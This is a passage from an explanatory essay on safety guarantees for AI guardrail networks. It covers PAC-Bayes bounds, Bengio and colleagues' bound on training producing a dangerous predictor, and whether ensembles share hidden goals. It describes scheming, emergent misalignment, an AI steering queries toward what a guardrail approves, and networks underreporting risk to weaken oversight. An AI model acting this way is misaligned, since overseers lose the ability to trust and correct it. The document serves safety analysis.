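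In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) reduce the loss of quality by first training a 4-billion-weight model with a large adapter on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They then train a tiny adapter to imitate the result and round its numbers to five levels. The bound still holds because it depends only on the final network, not on how it was found. The compact models kept 84 to 97 percent of the original's performance, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the measured accuracy.

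### Bounds for a network that nobody compressed

Compression changes the network. There are several ways to get a guarantee for a single network without it.

One can draw a network from $\rho$ once and keep it. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) describes "disintegrated" bounds for this case, which replace the KL with a quantity that depends on the ratio $\rho(w)/\pi(w)$ at the drawn weights. The probability in the guarantee is then over both the draw and the data. For a guardrail, this would mean adding random noise to the trained weights once and using the resulting network for every query. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) proposes a general way to convert bounds on random predictors into bounds on single predictors, including majority votes.

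*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) gives a bound for the noise-free network at the center of $\rho$. Replacing the random network with the central one adds a term to the bound that depends on how sharply the network's outputs change with its weights.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, leave the network unchanged. They train a simpler surrogate with a good bound of its own, then count how often the two disagree on unlabeled examples. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree, so the original's error is at most the sum of the two rates. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a PAC-Bayes bound limited the surrogate's error to 14 percent. The allowance for disagreement added roughly 14 points, which brought the bound on the classifier's error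 to 28 percent. Its measured error was 5.8 percent.

Their lowest bound for that classifier, 17.4 percent, came from an ordinary held-out test rather than PAC-Bayes, using a surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. Lamb and colleagues also got tighter bounds from a held-out test on their two smallest datasets once they set aside about 10 percent of the data, and on a dataset of about 29,000 examples, 1 percent was enough. If a network in the opening example made errors on 2 percent of 10,000 fresh test questions, its true error would be at most about 2.4 percent with 95 percent confidence, compared with 13.4 percent from PAC-Bayes. PAC-Bayes is most useful when labeled examples are too scarce to set any aside.

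### What a guardrail would need

Certificates like these can rule out broad failure. With a bound of 16.9 percent, a guardrail can't be wrong on a third of the queries it was certified for. But a dangerous guardrail might be wrong on only one query in a million, and the bound is too loose to rule out errors that rare.

Suppose the training error is exactly zero. The theorem then simplifies to

$$R(\rho)\le 1-\exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}\right)$$

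With 60,000 examples and a KL of 5,000 nats, the bound is still 8 percent. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about 5 billion examples with no errors. The 80-bit adapter, whose KL is about 63 nats once the code includes its own length, would require about 76 million.

The bound is also harder to tighten for a network that reports probabilities, because even a perfect one has a loss above zero. If the right answer is 0.9, the expected squared error of that answer is 0.09. With an average loss of 0.1, even the 80-bit adapter would need about 15 trillion examples to bring the bound within a millionth of the measured loss, and it would still be unclear how much of that loss was avoidable. A training objective that is zero only at the target posterior would remove this minimum loss, as long as its values had an upper limit. Even then, one disastrous answer in a million would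 barely change the average.

*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) extends the theory to measures of risk other than the plain average. Such measures can give rare queries more weight, but they don't provide more examples of them.

The theorem also requires the training examples to come from the same source as the queries in use. Those queries can be attacks. One of Lamb and colleagues' datasets consists of attempts to trick chatbots into harmful answers, and its 792 examples were enough for bounds between 36 and 40 percent. But the guarantee no longer holds if the monitored AI, its instructions or the mix of requests changes, and someone then has to label new examples and recompute the bound. Zhu and colleagues state the same restriction for their bounds.

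If no query becomes more than $k$ times as common as it was in the sample, the error in use is at most $k$ times the bound. Suppose a dangerous query makes up one in a million of the examples, but an AI learns that the guardrail approves this query and makes it a tenth of the queries it sends. Then $k$ is at least 100,000, and even a bound of one in a thousand would give a limit of at least 100, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. An AI that adapts to the guardrail's decisions also breaks the assumption of independent examples, since each query depends on the answers to earlier ones.

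The average error over $\rho$ can also be low even if a few of the networks are bad. If one network in 100 approves a poisoning on one query in a million, the average error rises by one part in 100 million. Someone who deploys a single network needs to know the chance that it is a bad one, which is closer to what Bengio and colleagues try to bound for Scientist AI.

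## A bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor

A town that trains one guardrail network gets whichever network its random seed produces. In a 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat that network as a single draw from the distribution of training outcomes and give an upper limit on the chance that it is dangerous. The limit is the share of dangerous networks before training multiplied by the factor by which training can raise that share. The proof is short, and the limit's usefulness depends mostly on whether this product is small.

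### Dangerous predictors

The designers first choose a harmful event $H$, such as a mass poisoning. For each answer the system might release, the guardrail uses the network to estimate the probability of $H$ if the system releases the answer and the probability if it withholds the answer. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by $\alpha$ or more.

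A separate limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, applies to the whole deployment. Let $\gamma_Q$ stand for using predictor $Q$ behind its own guardrail, and let "silence" stand for never answering. With $P_n$ as the target posterior, the risk that $Q$ adds is

$$a_H(Q)=\max\big\{0,\ \mathrm{logit}\,P_n(H\mid\gamma_Q)-\mathrm{logit}\,P_n(H\mid\text{silence})\big\}$$

A predictor is dangerous if $a_H(Q)>A_{\text{safe}}$. Suppose the chance of a mass poisoning is 0.001 if the system never answers and 0.01 if it uses a certain network. Using the network raises the log-odds by 2.3, so the network is dangerous if $A_{\text{safe}}=1$.

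This definition does not depend on motives, so a network with a hidden goal and a network with an ordinary fault are equally dangerous if they add the same risk. It compares the network with the target posterior, not with the truth. If the prior and the data give almost no weight to the theory that the disinfectant turns toxic, a network that ignores this theory counts as safe even if the theory is true.

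### The proof

The theorem compares networks only with others of similar loss. Divide the possible losses into narrow bands $B$ of equal width. Let $\nu_0$ be the distribution of networks at initialization, $\nu_t$ the distribution after $t$ training steps, and $\mathcal A$ the set of dangerous predictors. The first quantity is the largest dangerous share of any band at initialization:

$$R_{\text{shell}}=\sup_B\,\nu_0(\mathcal A\mid B)$$

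The second, $C_{\text{bad}}$, limits how far training can raise that share. For every step and every band,

$$\nu_t(\mathcal A\mid B)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(\mathcal A\mid B)$$

The bound then follows by adding up the bands:

$$\begin{aligned}\nu_t(\mathcal A)&=\sum_B\nu_t(\mathcal A\mid B)\,\nu_t(B)\\&\le\sum_B C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(\mathcal A\mid B)\,\nu_t(B)\\&\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}\end{aligned}$$

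If at most one in a billion networks in each band is dangerous at initialization, and training raises that share by a factor of at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million. Unlike the argument from the unique minimum, this bound applies even when training stops early.

The inequality that defines $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an assumption, and it constrains little unless $C_{\text{bad}}$ is limited. If the initial share were one in a billion in every band, a training process that produced only dangerous networks would still satisfy the inequality, with $C_{\text{bad}}$ equal to a billion. A very small $R_{\text{shell}}$ therefore isn't enough to make the bound small.

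### Ten thousand errors

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with the mental-health chatbot, which can cause its harm only if the guardrail makes about 10,000 wrong judgments. Suppose 1 percent of the networks in a band make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share of networks making all of them would be

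$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$$

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) had made the same argument with the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good and a win takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability $10^{-200}$.

The 2026 paper calls the independence assumption a heuristic, and the theorem doesn't use it. Without that assumption, the number can change greatly. If one network in a million has a single fault that makes it underestimate every harm that builds up slowly, the dangerous share is at least one in a million. The 100 BERT networks show that such faults occur. If a network had an independent 50 percent chance of getting each of 1,000 passive sentences right, the probability that it got at most 40 right would be below $10^{-200}$. But all 100 networks scored 4 percent or less, probably because they shared a shortcut.

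One such fault can easily arise because of the guardrail's rule. An untrained network may output about 0.5 for every question. It then assigns the same probability of harm to releasing an answer as to withholding it. The difference is zero, so a guardrail with any positive $\alpha$ blocks nothing. If the chatbot would harm people without a guardrail, this fault alone produces all 10,000 errors.

An appendix to the paper counts initial outputs near 0.5 as favorable because the errors it considers require the estimated harm to fall below a small fixed threshold. That reasoning suits a guardrail that compares the estimate with a limit, but not one that compares two estimates. Since $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the share in the worst band, a high-loss band full of networks with outputs near 0.5 could push it close to 1 and make the bound useless. A second rule that blocks any answer with a high absolute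 estimate of harm would help. So would a bound that counts only the bands where training ends up, since training on safety queries penalizes a network that ignores the effect of releasing an answer.

The argument doesn't cover harms that a single error can cause. In the reservoir example, one wrong approval is enough to poison people. If 1 percent of the networks in a band would make that error, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least 1 percent.

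### Random networks with a low loss

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything a randomly initialized network couldn't do "except if you're incredibly unlucky". The theorem needs the stronger premise that dangerous networks are rare among random networks that already have a low loss.

Suppose random initialization produces a low-loss network with probability $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and half of all such low-loss networks are dangerous. Then almost no random networks would be both low-loss and dangerous, but $R_{\text{shell}}$ would still be at least one half. An ordinary random network can't carry out a plan because it encodes no knowledge of the world. A random network with a low loss would have to predict how chemicals react and how people deceive each other, so we would need a separate argument that it is harmless.

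Sampling random networks can't provide such a bound. Someone who guesses the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random gets at least 900 right with probability below $10^{-159}$. Random networks favor simple functions, so they may do better than a guesser on some tasks, but nobody could draw enough of them to find one that predicts the world well. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither $R_{\text{shell}}$ nor $C_{\text{bad}}$ is directly computable in practice.

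The low-loss bands also depend on whether the exact posterior would make a safe guardrail. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, the chance of harm starts at 0.001, each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and the increases add up. The guardrail releases every answer, and the chance of harm rises to about 0.13. Networks very close to the target would do the same, so they would also be dangerous, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be close to 1. One remedy is to give the whole deployment a risk budget and subtract from it with each release.

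### When harmful errors cost little

The appendix derives a more detailed limit for each band:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal A\mid B)\le\exp\big[K_B(t)+K_B^{\mu}+\ln N_H(B)-d_B\Psi_B\big]$$

The last term, the sparsity exponent, measures how rare harmful patterns of error are in an evenly spread population of predictors with similar loss. The other terms weaken the bound. $K_B^\mu$ allows for an initialization that favors dangerous predictors, $N_H(B)$ is the number of different harmful patterns, and $K_B(t)$ allows for training that concentrates on them.

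The simplest case treats a predictor's errors as an arrow pointing in a random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, roughly one per query. Harm depends on $m$ of these dimensions. Let $v$ be the fraction of the arrow's squared length that lies in the harmful dimensions, which averages $m/d$. For any larger $v$, the share of predictors that reach it is at most

$$\exp\left[-\frac d2\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m/d}+(1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right]$$

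With a million queries, 10,000 of them harmful, the average is 1 percent. If danger requires 10 percent, the exponent is about 72,000 nats, and the share is below $10^{-31{,}000}$. If 2 percent is enough, the exponent is only about 2,000 nats.

Bengio and colleagues expect the number of coordinated errors to limit the growth of $K_B(t)$ and $\ln N_H(B)$, but they give no constants. If each term equaled one nat per error, the two would total 20,000 nats. That would hardly affect the bound if danger requires 10 percent, but would make it useless if 2 percent is enough.

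The exponent can also collapse if the loss is flat in the harmful directions, meaning that errors on harmful queries barely raise the loss. Suppose the loss penalizes an error on a harmful query one hundredth as much as an equal error on any other query. Predictors in the same band can then make much larger errors on the harmful queries. The typical harmful fraction rises from 1 percent to about 50 percent, so nearly every predictor in the band exceeds 10 percent.

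Rare queries create this kind of flatness because they contribute so little to the average loss, and covering the safety queries doesn't prevent it. The sparsity argument is therefore strongest for harmful errors that clearly raise the training loss.

### Training without feedback about consequences

The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small starts from how training selects networks. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training that begins with a harmless network, which is random and ignorant, and aims at a harmless target. The hard part is keeping the network from acquiring goals in between. Their solution is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing rewards or selects a network for the effects of its answers.

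In the bank example, suppose the developers release two versions of a forecaster and keep the one whose forecasts prove more accurate. They could end up keeping a version that sets off panics and then correctly predicts bank failures. Consequence-invariant training rules out this kind of selection by requiring developers to choose between versions using data fixed before the run. They can use later events only as ordinary records in a new dataset for a new run. The network still learns to predict what its answers would cause.

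The paper also defines consequence invariance as a symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be a reshuffling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if every predictor $Q$ has the same loss as its reshuffled version $\sigma Q$, and an update from $Q$ to another predictor $Q'$ is as likely as one from $\sigma Q$ to $\sigma Q'$.

One of the paper's examples is a counter that moves one step right or left at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the released prediction, within limits of 25 and 75 percent, so any prediction in that range is correct once the system releases it. A biased predictor could steer the counter toward +10, but one with mirror symmetry can't, because any push toward +10 on one side of 0 is matched by an equal push toward −10 on the other. It can still steer the counter toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror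 image.

Real networks make lopsided errors, so the proposal requires symmetry only of the training process, not of each network, which gives weaker protection. If initialization is symmetric too, training is as likely to produce a network that steers toward +10 as one that steers toward −10, but both could be common. With 1,000 equivalent targets, the chance that a run steers toward any particular one is at most 1 in 1,000. Some harms don't have such equivalents. Reducing human oversight would help with many different goals, so networks with 1,000 different goals might all do it.

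Bengio and colleagues call the formal symmetry a strong requirement that is hard to test from a network's behavior, and its relation to the informal rule against feedback is still an open question. They also infer that if training doesn't reward danger, it won't concentrate much on dangerous networks. But training can favor an unrewarded trait if the trait accompanies something that lowers the loss. The BERT networks' failure on passive sentences seems to have arisen this way, since the word-overlap shortcut worked well on ordinary questions.

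Published criticism mostly concerns the wider plan and predates the theorem. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the consequences of the plan succeeding haven't been thought through. In an online discussion of the 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues, one commenter doubted that it provided any assurance of safety. According to another comment, the distinction between Scientist AI and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding outcomes, no longer holds at high capability. A reply defended the basic idea that training on outcomes makes a dangerous agent more likely. The theorem makes the disagreement more precise, because both sides can ask how large $C_{\text{bad}}$ is under a given training method.

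### Whether training samples fairly

$C_{\text{bad}}$ would be close to 1 if training chose fairly among networks of similar loss, in proportion to how common they were at initialization. An exact sample from a Gibbs posterior has nearly this property if its prior is the initialization distribution. Within a band of width $\Delta$, the factor $e^{-\lambda J}$ that favors low losses varies by at most $e^{\lambda\Delta}$, so

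$$C_{\text{bad}}\le e^{\lambda\Delta}$$

With $\lambda$ equal to a million and bands one millionth wide, $C_{\text{bad}}$ is at most about 2.7.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each training step, samples from such a distribution if it runs for long enough. But *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that this would take unrealistically long. The paper also argues that ordinary training probably doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding noise to reduce the concentration on dangerous networks, but leave its effect on $C_{\text{bad}}$ to future work.

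Experiments offer some support for approximate fairness. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard et al., 2020) studied networks that fit their training data perfectly and grouped them by the labels they gave to a set of test examples. It compared how often stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, produced each set of labels with the posterior probability of those labels under random weights. These probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the two measures correlated well for SGD and several variants, including Adam. The paper concludes that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser". Changing the batch size shifted the results, although changing the learning rate could compensate.

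*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already compared training with approximate Bayesian sampling on a small logical task and discussed possible signs that the two sometimes differ.

These results make extreme unfairness less likely for common outcomes, but the theorem is about rare ones. A thousandfold preference for one kind of network would raise $C_{\text{bad}}$ to 1,000, but it would be hard to see on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude. Networks that label the test examples identically can also differ on every question about harm.

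The bias toward simple functions both supports and weakens the safety argument. It makes an elaborate deception with many special cases unlikely, but it also makes a broad, simple fault, such as underestimating all slow harms, much more likely than we would estimate by treating each error as independent.

A similar dispute about counting arose over scheming, in which an AI hides its goals in order to gain power later. One argument is that many more kinds of goals would lead a high-scoring AI to scheme than would not, so training will probably produce a schemer. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* quotes a rebuttal by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that the same kind of counting would show that neural networks never generalize, since far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and succeed. The objection applies equally to counts used to argue for safety. The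 number of harmful patterns matters only once each is weighted by how likely initialization and training are to produce it.

### Testing the bound with repeated runs

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and LawZero proposes experiments to test them. Researchers would train many networks independently, group them into narrow bands by loss, and search each band for dangerous networks. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not prove it, because a search can miss dangerous networks and trained networks are not a random sample of their band.

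However, repeated runs can bound the overall chance $\nu_t(\mathcal A)$ directly, without an estimate of $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$. If 1 percent of training outcomes were dangerous, 300 independent runs would include no dangerous network only about 5 percent of the time. So if researchers find none in 300 runs, they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million runs. At the earlier estimate of $62 million for one large network, even 300 runs would cost about $19 billion. Researchers could afford the test on small networks, but the result would then apply only to small networks.

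The calculation also assumes that researchers can recognize a dangerous network. If their tests catch only half of the dangerous networks, the limit after 300 clean runs is about 2 percent. If no test includes the queries on which a network fails, the runs give no limit. By definition, recognizing danger requires comparing the outcome with the target posterior, which nobody can compute for the questions that matter most.

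Problems small enough for an exact sum avoid this difficulty and allow a rough measurement of $C_{\text{bad}}$. Researchers could define a harmful event in a simulated world, train 3,000 small networks, and use noisy sampling to collect 3,000 others with the same losses. If 30 of the trained networks and 3 of the sampled ones were dangerous, training would have raised the dangerous share about tenfold. As a related check, Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether gradients, curvature or other quantities that influence training can predict which networks in a band are dangerous. If they can, training could favor dangerous networks by accident.

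## Whether networks trained the same way share the same hidden goal

The bound on dangerous predictors covers a single training run. A town could train five guardrail networks from different seeds and hope at least one has no hidden goal. This would help if hidden goals arise by chance in each run, but not if they come from something all the runs share.

### Chance and common causes

The argument that more seeds help rests on the observation that training doesn't fully determine a network's goal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the goals that fit everything an agent did in training its "training-compatible goal set". In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit its behavior. The argument's other premises are that the initial weights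 and the order of the data determine which of these goals a network learns, and that each seed sets the weights and the order independently. If so, a second network will usually have a different hidden goal or none.

The opposing argument is that many goals fit the data, but the random seed doesn't determine which one a network learns. The data, the objective and the architecture make some goals easier to learn than others. Members of an ordinary ensemble share all three, so if one member acquires a hidden goal because it is easy to learn, the others probably will too.

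Bengio and colleagues describe two causes of hidden goals, neither of which would be removed by training with a new random seed. They worry that networks pick up human drives by imitating human text, and that training then rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. Their plan tries to remove both causes. They argue that any remaining link between training and danger would be accidental, but an accidental pattern in a fixed dataset is present for every seed.

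The disagreement is part of a wider debate about path dependence, which Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* as the sensitivity of a network's behavior to the details of its training. They ask whether properties such as "deceptiveness" and "goal" would vary between runs, and remain mostly agnostic. In a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger leans slightly toward low path dependence, in which similar runs produce much the same network. The evidence for this includes the finding by Mingard and colleagues that ordinary training resembles random sampling, and "grokking", where a network does badly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then learns the exact rule. As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites the 100 BERT networks and reinforcement learning, where the same setup can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

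The more often training runs converge on the same hidden goal, the less protection extra seeds give against it, but the more researchers can learn about other networks by testing one. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* suggested that how often runs converge varies between training methods, in which case designers may have some choice over it.

### Five networks from one method

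Suppose the designers are 99 percent sure that their training method is sound, meaning that one network in a million is dangerous. There is a 1 percent chance that the method is flawed, in which case half of the networks are dangerous. The probability that a single network is dangerous is then

$$0.99\times10^{-6}+0.01\times0.5\approx0.005$$

The probability that all five are dangerous is

$$0.99\times(10^{-6})^5+0.01\times0.5^5\approx0.0003$$

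This is about 3 in 10,000. Treating the five networks as independent would give $0.005^5$, or about 3 in a trillion, which is too low by a factor of 100 million.

The runs don't influence each other. For a given method, sound or flawed, each seed is an independent draw. The networks' risks are linked because nobody knows which kind of method it is. If the first network turns out to be dangerous, the method is almost certainly flawed, and the chance that the second is dangerous jumps from 0.5 percent to about 50 percent. In general, if a method produces a share $p$ of dangerous networks and we are unsure of $p$, then for $n$ networks

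$$P(\text{all } n \text{ dangerous})=\mathbb{E}[p^n]\ \ge\ (\mathbb{E}[p])^n$$

For two or more networks, the two sides are equal only if there is no uncertainty about $p$.

Each extra network in the example halves the risk, because the flaw gives each network an independent 50 percent chance of being dangerous. If the flaw made every network dangerous, the risk would stay at about 1 percent however many networks the town trained. Training more networks also doesn't reduce the risk that the bound on a single run rests on wrong assumptions, because all five runs share those assumptions.

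Extra networks might be more useful as evidence about the training method. If researchers could reliably recognize a dangerous network, finding ten safe ones in a row would lower the chance that the method is flawed from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. But tests could miss a hidden goal in all ten networks if it shows only in rare situations.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The most direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers can watch which goal an agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun after training and found that agents could ignore it and run to the end of the level. Agents did this less often when more of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, which suggests that the training data were largely the cause. The researchers also trained an agent to reach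 a yellow line in a maze. When they replaced it with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent consistently went to the gem.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) built a simpler maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in their seeds, which also determined the training mazes. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, although several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose it and others chose the gem. Most still moved efficiently.

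The way a computer stores color probably explains this. Yellow pixels have high red and green values, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from either. An agent that relies on the red values barely detects a green line, so it goes to the gem. The effect is clearest on a black background, where the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one.

Both arguments are partly right about these agents. The image format and the training mazes limited the goals an agent could learn, and the random seed determined which one it learned. Five agents would probably all make the same choice between a red line and a yellow gem, but not between a red line and a green one.

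Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An ensemble protects well against a fault this rare, because the other members would almost certainly lack it. But a developer would need to train about 1,500 agents to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one with the fault. In these small mazes, a "goal" is just the object an agent walks to, so the numbers may not apply to larger systems.

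### Language models trained on bad examples

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to express a wish to harm people or take over the world in answer to unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, resembles an acquired hidden goal, although researchers mostly measure it by what a model writes, not by what it tries to bring about.

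Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested whether training on insecure code made 12 open models more misaligned than training on secure code, using two seeds for each model. They trained one copy of each model on each kind of code, had both copies complete 240 neutral sentences, and scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two models were significantly more misaligned after insecure code on both seeds, and three others were on only one seed.

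The three mixed results are weak evidence that the outcome depends on chance. In all three models, the difference had the same sign on both seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was 1.0 points on one seed and 2.1 on the other, and only the larger difference was statistically significant. Measurement noise could produce the same pattern. Model size mattered more clearly, since only models with more than 200 billion weights showed the effect on both seeds. The seed did affect the timing. In one run of the 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model, misalignment appeared after step 12 of 40, and in the other it appeared after step 24.

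Other experiments changed the training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training GPT-4o on bad advice in many fields made it broadly misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. The models gave misaligned answers 27, 35 and 27 percent of the time on 168 prompts outside these subjects. The researchers also measured how fine-tuning changed each model's preference between a fixed harmful answer and a harmless one. Each model shifted toward the harmful answer in at least 49 of 50 pairs. The researchers had selected these pairs from the medical model's outputs, but the financial and sports models shifted the same way. In a separate set of ten pairs, each model shifted toward the harmful answer in nine.

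Changing the subject of the training data therefore did little to make the harmful answers differ. One reason may be that fine-tuning brings out something already in the base model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules to find a better-aligned solution, but found no strong example that fit the training data equally well.

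Equal misalignment scores don't show that two models have the same goal. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behavior across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They found that models with similar overall scores could behave badly in very different ways.

### Traits that pass between models

Networks can also come to share a trait by learning from the same source. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the data, and each "student" model trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The students acquired the preference, although the sequences contained no mention of an animal. The preference did not transfer between models with different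 initial weights. Cloud and colleagues explained mathematically that if two networks start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs tends to move it in the same direction as the other.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether a shared start is really necessary, using models with 160 million weights. They compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the median increase in those cases:

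| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The transfer is much stronger when the models share a starting point, but some preferences also passed between models that differed in size or architecture.

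The result matters for designing an ensemble, although an animal preference is far from a hidden goal. If a single language model rewrote the training text for all five guardrail networks, all five could pick up its traits, and people reading the text might not notice them. In these small models, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, and 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained. Giving each network its own initial weights would probably weaken such transfer but not prevent it.

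### Errors that different developers' models share

Models from different developers differ in seed, code, architecture and much of their data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time.

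On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Kim and colleagues estimated that, on this leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. Pairs of models with average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40 percent of the time. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options or faulty answer keys, which would affect even unrelated models.

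More capable models also make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Two yes-or-no guardrails that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of questions by chance. If they agree on 94 percent, $\kappa$ is 0.67. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and they suggest that switching architectures may not be enough to reverse this trend.

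They also had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A guardrail network may likewise approve a mistake it would have made itself.

These studies count answers, whereas a guardrail outputs probabilities. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o and older versions of Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. That figure overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and every model has the same outcome subtracted. Suppose every event is a fair coin toss and two forecasters report 0.5 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96, even though their departures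 from the correct probability are unrelated. A better test would compare each forecast with the target posterior, but nobody knows that posterior for real events.

Another of Spiro's results avoids this problem. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would still give estimates about 11 points too high on average.

### Different goals, same answers

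Even if each seed gave a network a different hidden goal, the networks might still give the same harmful answers. Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that self-preservation and gaining power are useful for almost any goal. Suppose one guardrail network favors outcomes that enrich a certain company, and another favors outcomes that spread a certain ideology. Less human oversight might help both networks achieve their goals, so both might report too low a risk when asked how dangerous it would be to switch off a town's safety inspections. If the question instead concerned a contract for the company, a distorted answer would serve only the first network's goal.

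An ensemble with varied goals therefore protects better against harms that serve one particular goal than against harms that serve nearly all of them. Conflict between the goals could reduce this weakness. If switching off the inspections would hand control to the company, the network that favors the ideology might have a reason to report the full risk, or to exaggerate it. Whether such conflict helps probably depends on whether an action only weakens human oversight or also determines who gains from it.

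Networks without any goals can fail together too, if they all rely on the same shortcut.

### Making members more independent

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied reward models, networks that predict how highly people will rate a response. A language model trained to get high predicted ratings tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and both worked better than a single reward model. But the language model still found bad responses that every member of the ensemble overrated, because the members made similar errors. A guardrail faces a very similar problem when an AI searches for actions the guardrail will approve.

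Using different training data may add little to the differences between models. When Chang and colleagues changed the data as well as the pretraining seed, the correlation between two models in which harmful prompts they answered fell only from 0.81 to 0.78.

Developers can also select ensemble members for diversity. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers. To estimate how differently two models write, they measured how much a file-compression program could exploit similarities between their answers, after correcting for length and the mix of characters. Under majority vote, the most diverse groups of five models gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equally capable models. Tieman and Markou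 think the gain was modest partly because the available models are so alike.

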